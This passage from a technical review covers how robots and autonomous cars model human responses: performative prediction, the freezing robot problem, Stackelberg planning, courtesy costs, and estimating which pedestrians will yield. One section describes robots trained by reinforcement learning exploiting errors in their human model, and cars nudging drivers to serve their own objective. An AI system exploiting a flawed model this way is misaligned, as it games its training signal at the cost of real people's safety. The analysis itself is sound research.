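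A human model learned from recordings can work less well just because the robot drives differently from the people recorded. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) measures this problem in learned traffic simulators with the *policy confusion rate*, the share of scenes in which the simulated traffic becomes more realistic if the robot's car replays its recorded path instead of following its own policy. The usual tests can miss such problems because they leave out some of the road users who affect the robot's car. When the tests included them, scenes that had seemed well simulated turned out to be worse. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the field still lacks standard tests of whether generated traffic responds correctly when a car does something new.

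People's behaviour can also change once the robot acts on the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes a default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that people produce when somebody acts on that model's predictions. If $\ell$ measures the prediction error, then retraining on the new data gives the next model:

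$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Such a model predicts the behaviour it causes at least as well as any other model of its kind.

In a corridor, $\theta$ could be the share of people the robot expects to yield. The robot drives more boldly when it expects more people to yield. Suppose the share who actually yield is $0.2 + 0.5\,\theta$. If the estimate from the first recordings is 0.8, only 0.6 will yield. Retraining the model on this result lowers its prediction to 0.6, but then only 0.5 will yield. The next round gives 0.45, and with further retraining the prediction and the behaviour converge to 0.4.

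Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this under three conditions:

- The error function is smooth, which they express with a constant $\beta$.
- It is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount $\gamma$ everywhere and so has one clear minimum.
- A change in the model changes people's behaviour by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/\beta$.

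For squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. In the corridor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to the stable model.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose that people yield to a cautious robot but not to a pushy one, so that everybody yields if $\theta$ is below one half and nobody does otherwise. The model's prediction will then alternate between 1 and 0 forever as it is retrained. Perdomo and colleagues give this counterexample in abstract form.

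People could also do the reverse, with 90% yielding to a pushy robot and 10% to a cautious one. There are then two stable models, and which one the robot learns depends on the first recordings. A robot that expects only 10% of people to yield acts cautiously, so its prediction is correct, but it hardly gets down the corridor.

A stable model also doesn't always have the lowest error. In the example that settles at 0.4, the stable model has an expected squared error of 0.24. A model that predicts nobody will yield makes the robot so timid that only one person in five does. Because people then behave more uniformly, that model's error is only 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best one are close together if people respond only weakly to changes in the model. But "stable" and "best" are both defined by prediction error, so a model can be either one while the robot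 does its job badly.

The original conditions require a model's error to be convex in its parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets people's behaviour depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the limit on how strongly people respond. It proves convergence to stability for any algorithm that keeps updating and, in the long run, does as well on average as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. In the 1, 0, 1, 0 case no single model is stable, so only the mix of models used over time can be. The result is therefore less useful for a robot that has to commit to one policy.

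The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. The office worker breaks this assumption, because she steps aside for the braking robot on the first Monday but not on the second Friday. The results therefore apply better to reactivity than to adaptation. An engineer could collect new data after people's habits have settled, but Nikolaidis and colleagues' hallway experiment suggests that the settled habits may also depend on earlier experience.

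### Hidden causes and the average person

Recordings leave out the reasons for people's behaviour as well as the kind of driver. A pedestrian who slows down near a robot may be afraid of it, curious about it, or reading a message on her phone. Her behaviour looks similar in each case for a second or two, but then differs depending on the cause.

A model that has to give a single prediction will often average over the different ways people might react. Suppose that half of drivers yield, and that after a few seconds they are 20 m further back than those who don't. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is halfway between the two groups, 10 m from each, where there are no drivers. A model can avoid this by giving probabilities for several paths, but the planner then has to take all of them into account.

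*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners that did this to different degrees but used the same type of prediction model. An autonomous car joined a road from a slip road while another car approached, and the planner did not know how cooperative the other car was.

| How the planner predicted the other car | Collisions in 20 runs |
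|---|---|
| Ignored its own influence | 2 |
| Considered only the plan it had chosen a moment earlier | 5 |
| Considered many plans, with the single most likely response to each | 4 |
| Considered several responses to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 3 |
| Considered several responses, with probabilities that changed as the merge unfolded | 0 |

Three of the planners that allowed for their own influence had more collisions than the one that ignored it, because they overestimated how likely the other car was to yield. But the numbers are small, so a few unlucky runs could change the order. The other cars were simulated with a fixed level of cooperativeness, whereas a real driver might become less cooperative when a car pushes in.

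The planner without collisions could edge forward and learn from the response. On the motorway, suppose that slowing down within a second is something 80% of yielding drivers do, and 10% of the others. If a driver has not slowed after a second, the probability that he will yield falls from 50% to 18%. A model needs only the last second of observations to make this inference.

Differences in experience are harder to detect, because a few seconds of movement may not reveal who is new to the robot. Suppose that 80% of people who are new to a robot step aside for it, but only 20% of people who know it well. If six in ten people in the recordings are new to it, the model will learn that 56% step aside. In a building that has just received its first robot, the true figure is 80%, and after a few months it may be close to 20%. The model is wrong at both times, even if the robot never changes. The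 slow variable $\phi$ in Sagheb and colleagues' model can store a person's experience, but learning how it changes still requires suitable data.

### One learning curve per person

Most datasets make it impossible to follow a person for long. *MotionLM* learns from nine-second windows, predicting the last eight seconds from the first. PeRoI covers two weeks at its two sites, but anyone who leaves the camera's view and returns gets a new number. Agrawal and colleagues stored no identifiable images, to protect privacy, so nobody can use PeRoI to compare a person's first encounter with a robot to her tenth.

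Even if researchers had permission to track people, they would collect examples of adaptation slowly. A worker who meets a robot 20 times provides 20 examples of how she reacts but only one of how she adapts. A dataset with 1,000 examples of adaptation would need 1,000 such workers. The robot would also have to keep the same policy throughout, or it would be hard to tell whether a worker had changed her habits or was just reacting to the new policy. Comparing five policies would take 5,000 workers.

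Laboratory studies can save time by putting the encounters close together, as Sagheb and colleagues did in their driving simulator. But people may learn differently when a night or a weekend separates the encounters, and there is little evidence either way because few studies cover more than one episode.

### How training finds the model's mistakes

Even a few errors in a human model can mislead a robot trained with it, because reinforcement learning favours whatever actions earn the most reward with the model, including those that work only because the model is wrong. Suppose ten manoeuvres are equally good in reality, and the model has a 50% chance of overrating each one, independently of the others. There is a 99.9% chance that it overrates at least one, in which case the robot will choose an overrated manoeuvre.

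Suppose that in the motorway example, merging is worth 1 if the other driver yields and −3 if he doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. If the model predicts that 90% of drivers yield, merging seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the robot learns to merge every time. But only 50% of all drivers would yield, so merging every time is actually worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, which is worse than always waiting. The people in the recordings merged in front of only half of the drivers, and the model was right about those. Training makes the robot merge in front of the other half too, and the model is mostly wrong about them.

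*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes this incentive for robots that learn to collaborate by training with a model of a person. During training, the robot explores situations that rarely came up between people, where it can exploit the model's biases. Tang and colleagues recommend that a model detect plans unlike those in its training data, so that a planner can't exploit the model's errors about them. This check would help with strange manoeuvres, but the merging robot would probably pass it, since each of its merges looks much like the recorded ones.

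Yang and colleagues present exploitation as a reason to build better human models but do not measure how much it reduces performance, so the size of the problem is less certain than the mechanism. Exploitation could help explain why more lifelike human models did not consistently produce better robots in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

### Making do with less data

If suitable recordings are scarce, an engineer can build some knowledge into the model before training. Agrawal and colleagues did this by giving each force its own small network and adding synthetic examples of how pedestrians avoid each other. This approach needs less data but limits what the model can learn. The network for the robot's force takes only the robot's distance and direction as inputs, so it would predict the same push from a braking robot as from an accelerating one in the same place.

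Yang and colleagues instead build in the assumption that people are reasonably good at what they do. Behaviour cloning normally starts with a network whose parameters are random, so before it sees any data, the simulated person acts more or less at random. With the *optimal behaviour prior*, training starts from a network that has already learned the task through self-play. The recordings then only have to teach it how people fall short of good play:

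$$\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{self-play}}, \qquad \text{then reduce } -\sum_{(s,\,a_H)} \log \pi_\theta(a_H \mid s)$$

The sum covers the recorded situations $s$ and the actions $a_H$ that people took in them. Training stops when the error on held-out recordings begins to rise, so the final model still depends heavily on its starting point. In another version, only the last layer of the network can change.

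Yang and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Their data came from a simulated person playing with a copy of itself, one game in each of 40 kitchens. They trained on half of these games. In five new kitchens, two cooks controlled by ordinary behaviour cloning got stuck and delivered no soup. The cooks that started from self-play finished the task and scored much closer to the simulated person.

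The prediction error on held-out data did not reveal this, because it was almost the same for both. People wait in about 55% of the time steps in this game, so a model can get a low error by predicting "wait" too often.

Robots trained with the better human models were also the best partners for the simulated person in almost all of the new kitchens, though sometimes by a slim margin. Robots trained with the ordinary models did worse than robots trained only through self-play, with no human data. A robot can learn little about teamwork from a partner that gets stuck, so this may not be a case of exploitation.

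These results show that the prior can save data, but not that it captures how people respond to robots. The recordings contained only the simulated person and its copy. Where they had no examples, the model defaulted to what a skilled player would do. That may be sensible when carrying soup, but in a corridor a skilled player would have no reason to walk up to a robot just to see whether it brakes, as visitors did with the shuttle at the trade fair. Yang and colleagues chose a simulated person partly to keep people's adaptation to the robot from complicating the comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps with adaptation.

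The prior does not reveal hidden causes either. It might let an engineer learn from a hundred recorded merges, instead of thousands, that 90% of drivers yield, but a robot that always merged would still find that only 50% yield.

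## What happens when a robot expects too much or too little yielding?

An engineer who can't learn from recordings how people will respond to a robot has to make an assumption, and the simplest is that they won't respond at all. A robot designed on that assumption will try to keep out of everybody's way, which seems safe but may leave it nowhere to go in a crowd.

### Why robots freeze

Suppose a robot predicts that a person will keep walking as she does now, but can't measure her velocity exactly. If the typical error is $\sigma_0$ in her present position and $\sigma_v$ in her velocity, the error in her predicted position after $\tau$ seconds is

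$$\sigma(\tau) = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_v^2\,\tau^2}$$

With errors of 0.1 m in position and 0.3 m/s in velocity, the uncertainty in her predicted position is 0.32 m after one second and 1.2 m after four. To be 95% sure of missing her, the robot has to stay about twice that far from the predicted position. At four seconds, that is 2.4 m on either side, so a single person seems to block every path in a corridor 3 m wide.

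*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even if nobody deliberately steps in front of it.

Many researchers blamed the spreading uncertainty. They built better models of how individuals walk, or held the uncertainty at a small value on the grounds that the robot would soon take another look. Trautman and Krause argue that this misses the main cause. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the reasoning. Let $f_R$ be the robot's path, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ the paths of $n$ people, and $c$ a cost that counts the length of the robot's path and any collisions. Given observations $z$, the planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost:

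$$J(f_R) = \int c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z)\; df_1 \cdots df_n$$

The probability $p$ does not depend on the robot's path, so the model assumes that nothing the robot does can change where people go. Even if the prediction is perfect and $p$ puts all its weight on a single set of paths, the robot must find a way between those fixed paths, and each additional person leaves it less room. Three people walking abreast can block a corridor even if the robot knows exactly where they are going. Uncertainty widens the area the robot must avoid around each person, so it freezes sooner.

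In this argument, a "perfect" prediction correctly describes what the three people would do if the robot weren't there. If the robot kept coming, though, they would probably fall into single file, like the pedestrians that Pelikan and colleagues filmed.

### Predicting people and the robot together

Trautman considers two ways to put the response back in. One is to predict people's paths given the robot's path, as if everybody would make room for whatever it chose to do. Trautman rejects this because it could produce an obnoxious and dangerous robot. The other is to treat the robot as one more walker and predict all the paths jointly. The model, called *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate probability distribution over smooth paths for each walker. It then multiplies these by a factor $\psi$ that makes near-collisions unlikely:

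$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi \prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z_i), \qquad \psi = \prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the people and the robot, $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$ at time $\tau$, $h$ sets the safety margin, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the probability is multiplied by 0.01 for each moment at which two walkers are in the same place. The factor is 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at $3h$. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

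For example, a person and a robot meet head-on, and each can go straight or step aside. Considered separately, the person has an 80% probability of going straight and the robot has 90%, since its goal is straight ahead. The model multiplies the probability that both go straight by 0.01, then rescales the probabilities of all the outcomes so that they sum to 1. The most likely outcome, at 63%, is then that the robot goes straight and the person steps aside. Overall, the model assumes a 70% probability that the person will step aside, up from 20%.

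If the robot had been only 80% likely to go straight, that figure would have been 55%. So the more likely the robot is to go straight, the more it expects her to move, although nothing about her has changed. Trautman answers that the observations eventually outweigh the assumption. If she keeps coming, her straight path becomes increasingly probable, and the robot goes around her.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot with a tablet for a face and a sun hat had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The researchers collected 488 runs over about three months. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

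The researchers compared a planner that predicted each person separately with two versions of the joint planner, one of which also allowed for several possible goals per person. The joint planners did much better, but more of their runs were in thin crowds. The last column of the table corrects for this by reweighting the published counts to match the mix of crowd densities the first planner faced.

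| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at equal crowd densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint prediction, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The best planner's advantage therefore shrinks from more than threefold to twofold. That is still substantial, although the joint planners had only a few runs in the densest crowds. All three consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

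The planner that predicted people separately crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but its steering was too imprecise to do this well. It rarely failed by freezing in place. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed down for anyone in the way, was always safe but froze in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced the crowd. Some people may have made room for the operator. The people in the experiment could also see the robot and had a reason to cooperate with it, so the results don't show how the joint model performs among people who ignore the robot.

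*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reduces freezing without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. The robot predicts where pedestrians will go, works out the zone where it would get stuck or be in the way, and steers around it. This reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult indoor scenarios. But the detour needs free space, and three people abreast in a corridor leave none. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes freezing partly to uncertainty, but concludes that a robot also needs a model of how people and robots jointly avoid collisions.

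### Planning on the driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, went to the other extreme. Their car assumes that a human driver will make the best response to its plan. Let $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ be the car's and the driver's sequences of actions over the next few seconds, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ their total rewards from the present state $x^0$. The car solves one optimization inside another:

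$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H), \qquad \mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

The car is the leader in a Stackelberg game because it computes the driver's best response to each plan it considers, then scores the plan and response together. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

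The car needs an estimate of what the driver wants. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes how to learn this from people in a driving simulator by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would make their recorded actions nearly optimal. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers choose, such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the road, and the algorithm fits the weights.

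As an example, suppose a car could merge 12 m ahead of a driver who would like a gap of 20 m. If she slows down by $b$ metres per second, the gap grows by $2b$ metres over two seconds. Let her cost, the negative of her reward, be

$$C_H = b^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(8 - 2b)^2$$

The first term is the annoyance of slowing down, and the second is her discomfort at the gap being 8 m too short. The cost is lowest at $b = 2$, which gives a final gap of 16 m. If the car requires a gap of 15 m, it can merge. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle would expect the gap to stay at 12 m and would wait. But if she doesn't slow down, the car that merged will be 3 m too close.

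In simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of drivers to slow them down and blocked two lanes to make them use a third. At a crossing, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. The optimization produced these maneuvers without programmers writing them in. The car backed up, for example, because that makes it safer for the other driver to go.

Sadigh and colleagues also tested the car with people in a driving simulator. According to Dragan, who worked on the study, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles, which is evidence that drivers responded roughly as the model predicted. However, the reward measured how well the car met its own objective, not whether the drivers were better off. The car's influence on drivers may also wear off, as it did in Sagheb and colleagues' driving simulator.

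### Drivers who don't optimize

People do not always choose the best response. Dragan describes a study in which a robot handed people an object to put down somewhere else. They tended to take it in the way most comfortable at that moment, even if they later had to twist their arm or change their grip. The robot planned for this mistake by assuming that people would think only about the handover. It held the object so that the most comfortable grip was also a good one for putting it down.

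Risk is harder to allow for. Suppose that a driver loses 3 seconds by yielding to a car that is edging into her lane. If she drives on, she usually loses no time, but there is a 5% chance that she has to brake violently, which she minds as much as a 40-second delay. Driving on is therefore as bad as a 2-second delay on average, so an optimal driver would drive on.

In *prospect theory*, a psychological model of choice under risk, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more. Suppose losses count double. If the driver's reference point is having yielded, driving on offers a 95% chance of gaining 3 seconds and a 5% chance of losing 37. That is worth $2.85 - 2 \times 1.85 = -0.85$, compared with 0 for yielding, so she yields. If her reference point is an undisturbed journey, both options can only lose time. Doubling the losses doesn't change which expected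 loss is smaller, so she drives on.

To allow for risk in its predictions, the car would also have to know what the driver compares the outcomes with, because allowing for risk doesn't simply make the predicted driver more timid.

Models often account for people not being optimal by adding noise. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) treats drivers as noisily optimal, and Dragan gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to $e^{R_H}$, where $R_H$ is the person's reward for that sequence. This covers drivers who sometimes make mistakes. But the sequence with the highest reward is always the most probable, so noise can't represent a driver who reliably yields when driving on would give the average driver a higher reward. Modeling that driver requires a different reward function.

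### The cost of being pushy

A car can predict drivers correctly and still be unpleasant to share a road with. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, point out that cars used to be too timid for selfishness to matter. Once a car can predict that people will brake for it, it has a reason to cut them off. They therefore add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\max\big\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big\}$$

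$C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what her cost would have been in some alternative situation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the difference. Following prospect theory, the car receives a penalty for making her worse off but no reward for making her better off.

In the merging example, the driver's cost would be zero if the car weren't there. Suppose the car's own cost is 3 for merging closely, 5 for speeding up to merge 16 m ahead, and 8 for merging behind her.

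| Car's plan | Driver's best response | Driver's cost | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge 12 m ahead | Slows by 2 m/s | 8 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Merge 16 m ahead | Slows by 1 m/s | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Merge behind | Keeps her speed | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The selfish car cuts in, the moderately courteous one leaves a bigger gap, and the very courteous one goes behind. Sun and colleagues saw the same changes in their simulations. Courtesy also helps when the driver yields less than expected, because a car that merges 16 m ahead has its 15 m gap even if she does not slow down. But the car still calculates her inconvenience from a model of what she wants, so a wrong model can also make it misjudge what is courteous.

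The choice of alternative also affects whether the car yields. Sun and colleagues consider three: a world without the car, one in which the car does everything it can to help the driver, and one in which it carries on as before. When a driver wants to turn right into the car's path, the car slows down for her under the first two. Under the third, it goes first and doesn't count this as inconveniencing her, because she would have had to wait anyway.

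Sun and colleagues also asked whether human drivers are courteous. They fitted two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway, then used each to predict another 53. The predictions with the courtesy term were much closer to what drivers did. Those 53 lane changes were not used for fitting, so the improvement can't be just the result of an extra term fitting the original data more closely. However, leaving a large gap behind also protects a driver from being hit from behind, so the result may partly reflect caution.

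People seem to notice whether a car takes account of them. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested three cars in a virtual-reality driving simulator, at junctions where it was unclear who should go first. One always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the other driver's actions in a way modelled on human drivers. People had significantly better experiences with the responsive car than with the others, even the one that always yielded, which required the least of other drivers.

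### Measuring both mistakes

Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, measured what each wrong assumption costs a robot. In their simulation, a robot crosses a square 12 m wide with 20 pedestrians in it. The pedestrians follow a rule called ORCA, which researchers originally developed to keep robots from colliding with each other. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are on a collision course, and that $\mathbf{u}$ is the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. ORCA makes each of them responsible for half of it. With $\mathbf{n}$ for the direction in which $A$ has to move away, $A$'s new velocity must satisfy

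$$\big(\mathbf{v}_A^{\text{new}} - (\mathbf{v}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u})\big)\cdot \mathbf{n} \;\ge\; 0$$

Among the velocities that satisfy this condition for everybody nearby, $A$ takes the one closest to its preferred velocity. In the simulation, reactive pedestrians apply this rule to the robot as well as to other pedestrians, while non-reactive pedestrians ignore the robot and apply it only to other pedestrians.

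Santjoko and colleagues trained one robot policy on crowds that yielded and another on crowds that ignored the robot. The policy that expected yielding reached its goal in 99.2% of runs when people yielded. When people ignored it, it succeeded in only 59.5% of runs and collided in the other 40.5%. The policy that didn't expect yielding succeeded in 97.2% of runs even when people ignored it. But when people yielded, it travelled 16.2 m on average to reach its goal, about 50% farther than the other policy's 10.7 m.

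A robot that followed ORCA succeeded in 93.1% of runs when people yielded and 66.4% when they did not. It made only half of the adjustment needed to avoid each collision and relied on people to make the other half, even when they would not yield.

The simulation also included a recent joint planner that Trautman helped to develop. It succeeded in 86.8% of runs when people yielded, but in 23.0% when they ignored it. This is evidence against the idea that observations will correct the assumption of cooperation in time. But this planner differs from the one used in the cafeteria, and it may not have been well tuned for this simulation, since it also ran out of time in about one in ten runs among people who yielded.

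### Adjusting to the people nearby

A robot could avoid both mistakes if it could tell who would respond to it. Santjoko and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability $b_i$ that pedestrian $i$ is reactive, using about two seconds of her movement, along with the movements of the robot and other people nearby. A value of 0.5 means the robot can't tell whether she is reactive, not that she will go halfway to avoid it.

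The simulator supplied the correct answers for training. When the robot first acted on the network's estimates, they were right only 77% of the time, because the robot got into situations that had been rare in the training data. The researchers let the robot drive, added the new situations and their correct answers to the data, and retrained the network. After three rounds, its accuracy was 85%.

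The robot then combines the estimates, giving more weight to people who are close and in front of it. If $d_i$ is a pedestrian's distance and $\psi_i$ her angle from the robot's heading, the combined value $\kappa$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, b_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{5\text{ m}}\Big)\cos\frac{\psi_i}{2}$$

Suppose one person is 1 m ahead and probably won't respond ($b = 0.1$), and another is 4 m ahead and probably will ($b = 0.9$). The nearer person has a weight of 0.8 and the farther one 0.2, so $\kappa$ is 0.26, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.5. If nobody is within 5 m, the robot sets $\kappa$ to 1 and takes the direct route.

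Finally, $\kappa$ controls how far the robot departs from its cautious policy. The researchers froze that policy's parameters, $\theta_0$, and trained a small correction, $\Delta\theta$, on crowds that yielded. While it drives, the robot uses

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \kappa\,\Delta\theta$$

The correction has about 3,500 parameters, compared with 2.5 million in the cautious policy. At $\kappa = 0$ the robot is fully cautious, and at $\kappa = 1$ it counts on people to yield. Intermediate values mix the parameters, but this does not guarantee intermediate behaviour.

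The obvious alternative is to train a single policy on many kinds of crowd so that it learns a compromise, and Santjoko and colleagues did this too. They tested every policy in five kinds of crowd: one in which everybody ignored the robot, one in which everybody yielded, and three that mixed the two behaviors. In the first mixed crowd, people who yielded and people who didn't mingled at random. In the second, they stayed in separate areas, and in the third, people kept switching between yielding and ignoring the robot. The table gives the results for the two uniform crowds and the averages for all five.

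| Policy | Success if all ignore it | Success if all yield | Average success | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on people who ignore it | 97.2% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 16.2 m |
| Trained on people who yield | 59.5% | 99.2% | 81.2% | 11.2 m |
| Trained on all five crowds | 91.9% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 14.6 m |
| Adjusted with estimates (variable κ) | 95.5% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 13.5 m |
| Fixed correction (κ = 0.2) | 93.8% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 14.5 m |

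On average, the adjustable policy travelled about a metre less than the policy trained on all five crowds, and succeeded very slightly less often. It was safer when everybody ignored the robot. In the three crowds that contained both kinds of people, which are probably the most realistic, it collided in 4.9% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the policy trained on all five. For these mixed crowds, the policy trained on all five, which is the simpler method, is the better choice for an engineer who cares more about collisions than about an extra metre.

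The last row also weakens the case for the estimator. A robot that always applied a fifth of the correction, without estimating anything, did slightly better on both averages than the policy trained on all five crowds. The estimator's paths were another metre shorter than this robot's, but its success rate was about one percentage point lower. Wrong estimates explain some of that drop, because the adjustable policy succeeded in 97.1% of runs when it received the true labels. Path lengths cover only successful runs, which makes policies that collide often look better than they are.

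These results depend on simulated pedestrians who either respond to the robot according to a rule or ignore it. In the crowd that changed over time, each pedestrian had a 5% chance of switching between these behaviors every quarter-second, or about once every five seconds on average. The estimator's accuracy fell to 77% in that crowd. The switches were random and unrelated to the robot. Unlike the office worker, no simulated pedestrian learned that the robot brakes and began to take advantage of it.

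Santjoko and colleagues also tried the estimator on recordings of real people near the moving robot in PeRoI. They counted people who avoided the robot as reactive and those who walked on as non-reactive. The estimator's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates for the two groups, was 73%, compared with 69% for an older method and 50% for guessing. But the test set contained only about 62 people, of whom about 18 had avoided the robot, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that the estimator is better than the older method. The labels are also doubtful, because someone who walked past at a distance might well have yielded if the robot had come closer.

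A physical robot completed all 30 trial runs with the adjustable policy, compared with 23 of 30 with the policy that expected yielding. It also travelled 26% less distance with the adjustable policy than with the cautious one. The three pedestrians in these trials were virtual, and the researchers told the robot which of them would yield. The robot has not yet navigated among real people using its own estimates of who will yield.

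### Acting in order to find out

A robot that only watches people is slow to learn how they will respond to it if they have nothing to respond to yet. It can learn faster by doing something that forces them to choose. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, researchers gave a car a reason to probe drivers, for example by inching forward at a junction to see whether it can go. The car did this to find out how people drive or whether they are paying attention, and it learned considerably more efficiently than a car that only watched.

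In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for *critical decision points*, the situations in which a person's next action reveals the most about her goal. Suppose a robot is helping somebody cook and doesn't know whether she is making pancakes or muffins. Both start with mixing batter, so the robot can't tell which by watching her mix it. Once the batter is ready, she will reach for either a pan or a muffin tin, and the robot can infer her goal from her choice.

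To find such points, the robot needs a list of possible goals and a collection of ways in which people might pursue each one. Let $\bar\pi_g(a_H \mid s, H)$ be the probability of the person's next action $a_H$ if her goal is $g$, averaged over these ways, where $s$ is the present state and $H$ the history of the interaction. The robot adds up how much these predictions differ between every pair of goals:

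$$M(s, H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s, H),\; \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s, H)\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, for example as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If pancake makers and muffin makers are both 95% likely to start by fetching flour and otherwise behave alike, $D$ is 0. If pancake makers are then 90% likely to reach for the pan and muffin makers only 10%, $D$ is 0.8. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the cook reach for the pan makes pancakes 90% likely.

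The robot considers possible sequences of its own and the person's next actions, then chooses an action that balances progress on the task against what it expects to learn. It might mix the batter itself, for example, so that she gets to the choice between pan and tin sooner. The balance matters because a robot that only seeks information can get in the way. Ghose and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind took many wrong actions while cooking.

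The method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with, both in a cooking task and in a game of hide-and-seek where the robot often could not see the person it was looking for. The robot and the person take turns in these tasks, unlike two people approaching a doorway at walking speed. Taking turns gives the robot time to plan and makes each action easy to interpret.

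The method also assumes that the person's goal stays the same during an interaction. This lets evidence accumulate, but makes the robot slow to detect a change of mind. If three actions in a row each favour pancakes by 9 to 1, the odds for pancakes are 729 to 1. If she then switches to muffins, three equally clear actions for muffins only bring the odds back to even. Santjoko and colleagues' estimator discards old evidence sooner because it uses only the last two seconds of data.

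A robot that tries to influence people is especially likely to run into this problem. When the office worker saw the robot drift towards the post room, she went for coffee first, so the robot's movement changed her goal. If the robot had moved that way to find out where she was going, it would have seen her head somewhere different from where she was going a minute earlier.

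## Can simulated partners prepare a robot for people who adapt?

Much of the research on building simulated partners for training uses a cooperative video game, because games take little compute to simulate and researchers can recruit people online for the final test.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version, a simplified form of the commercial game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, earning 20 points as a team. At each step, a cook can move one square, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

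The five original kitchens make cooperation difficult in different ways. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they have to circle a central counter without meeting head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything needed for a soup. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs.

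### Why self-play produces private conventions

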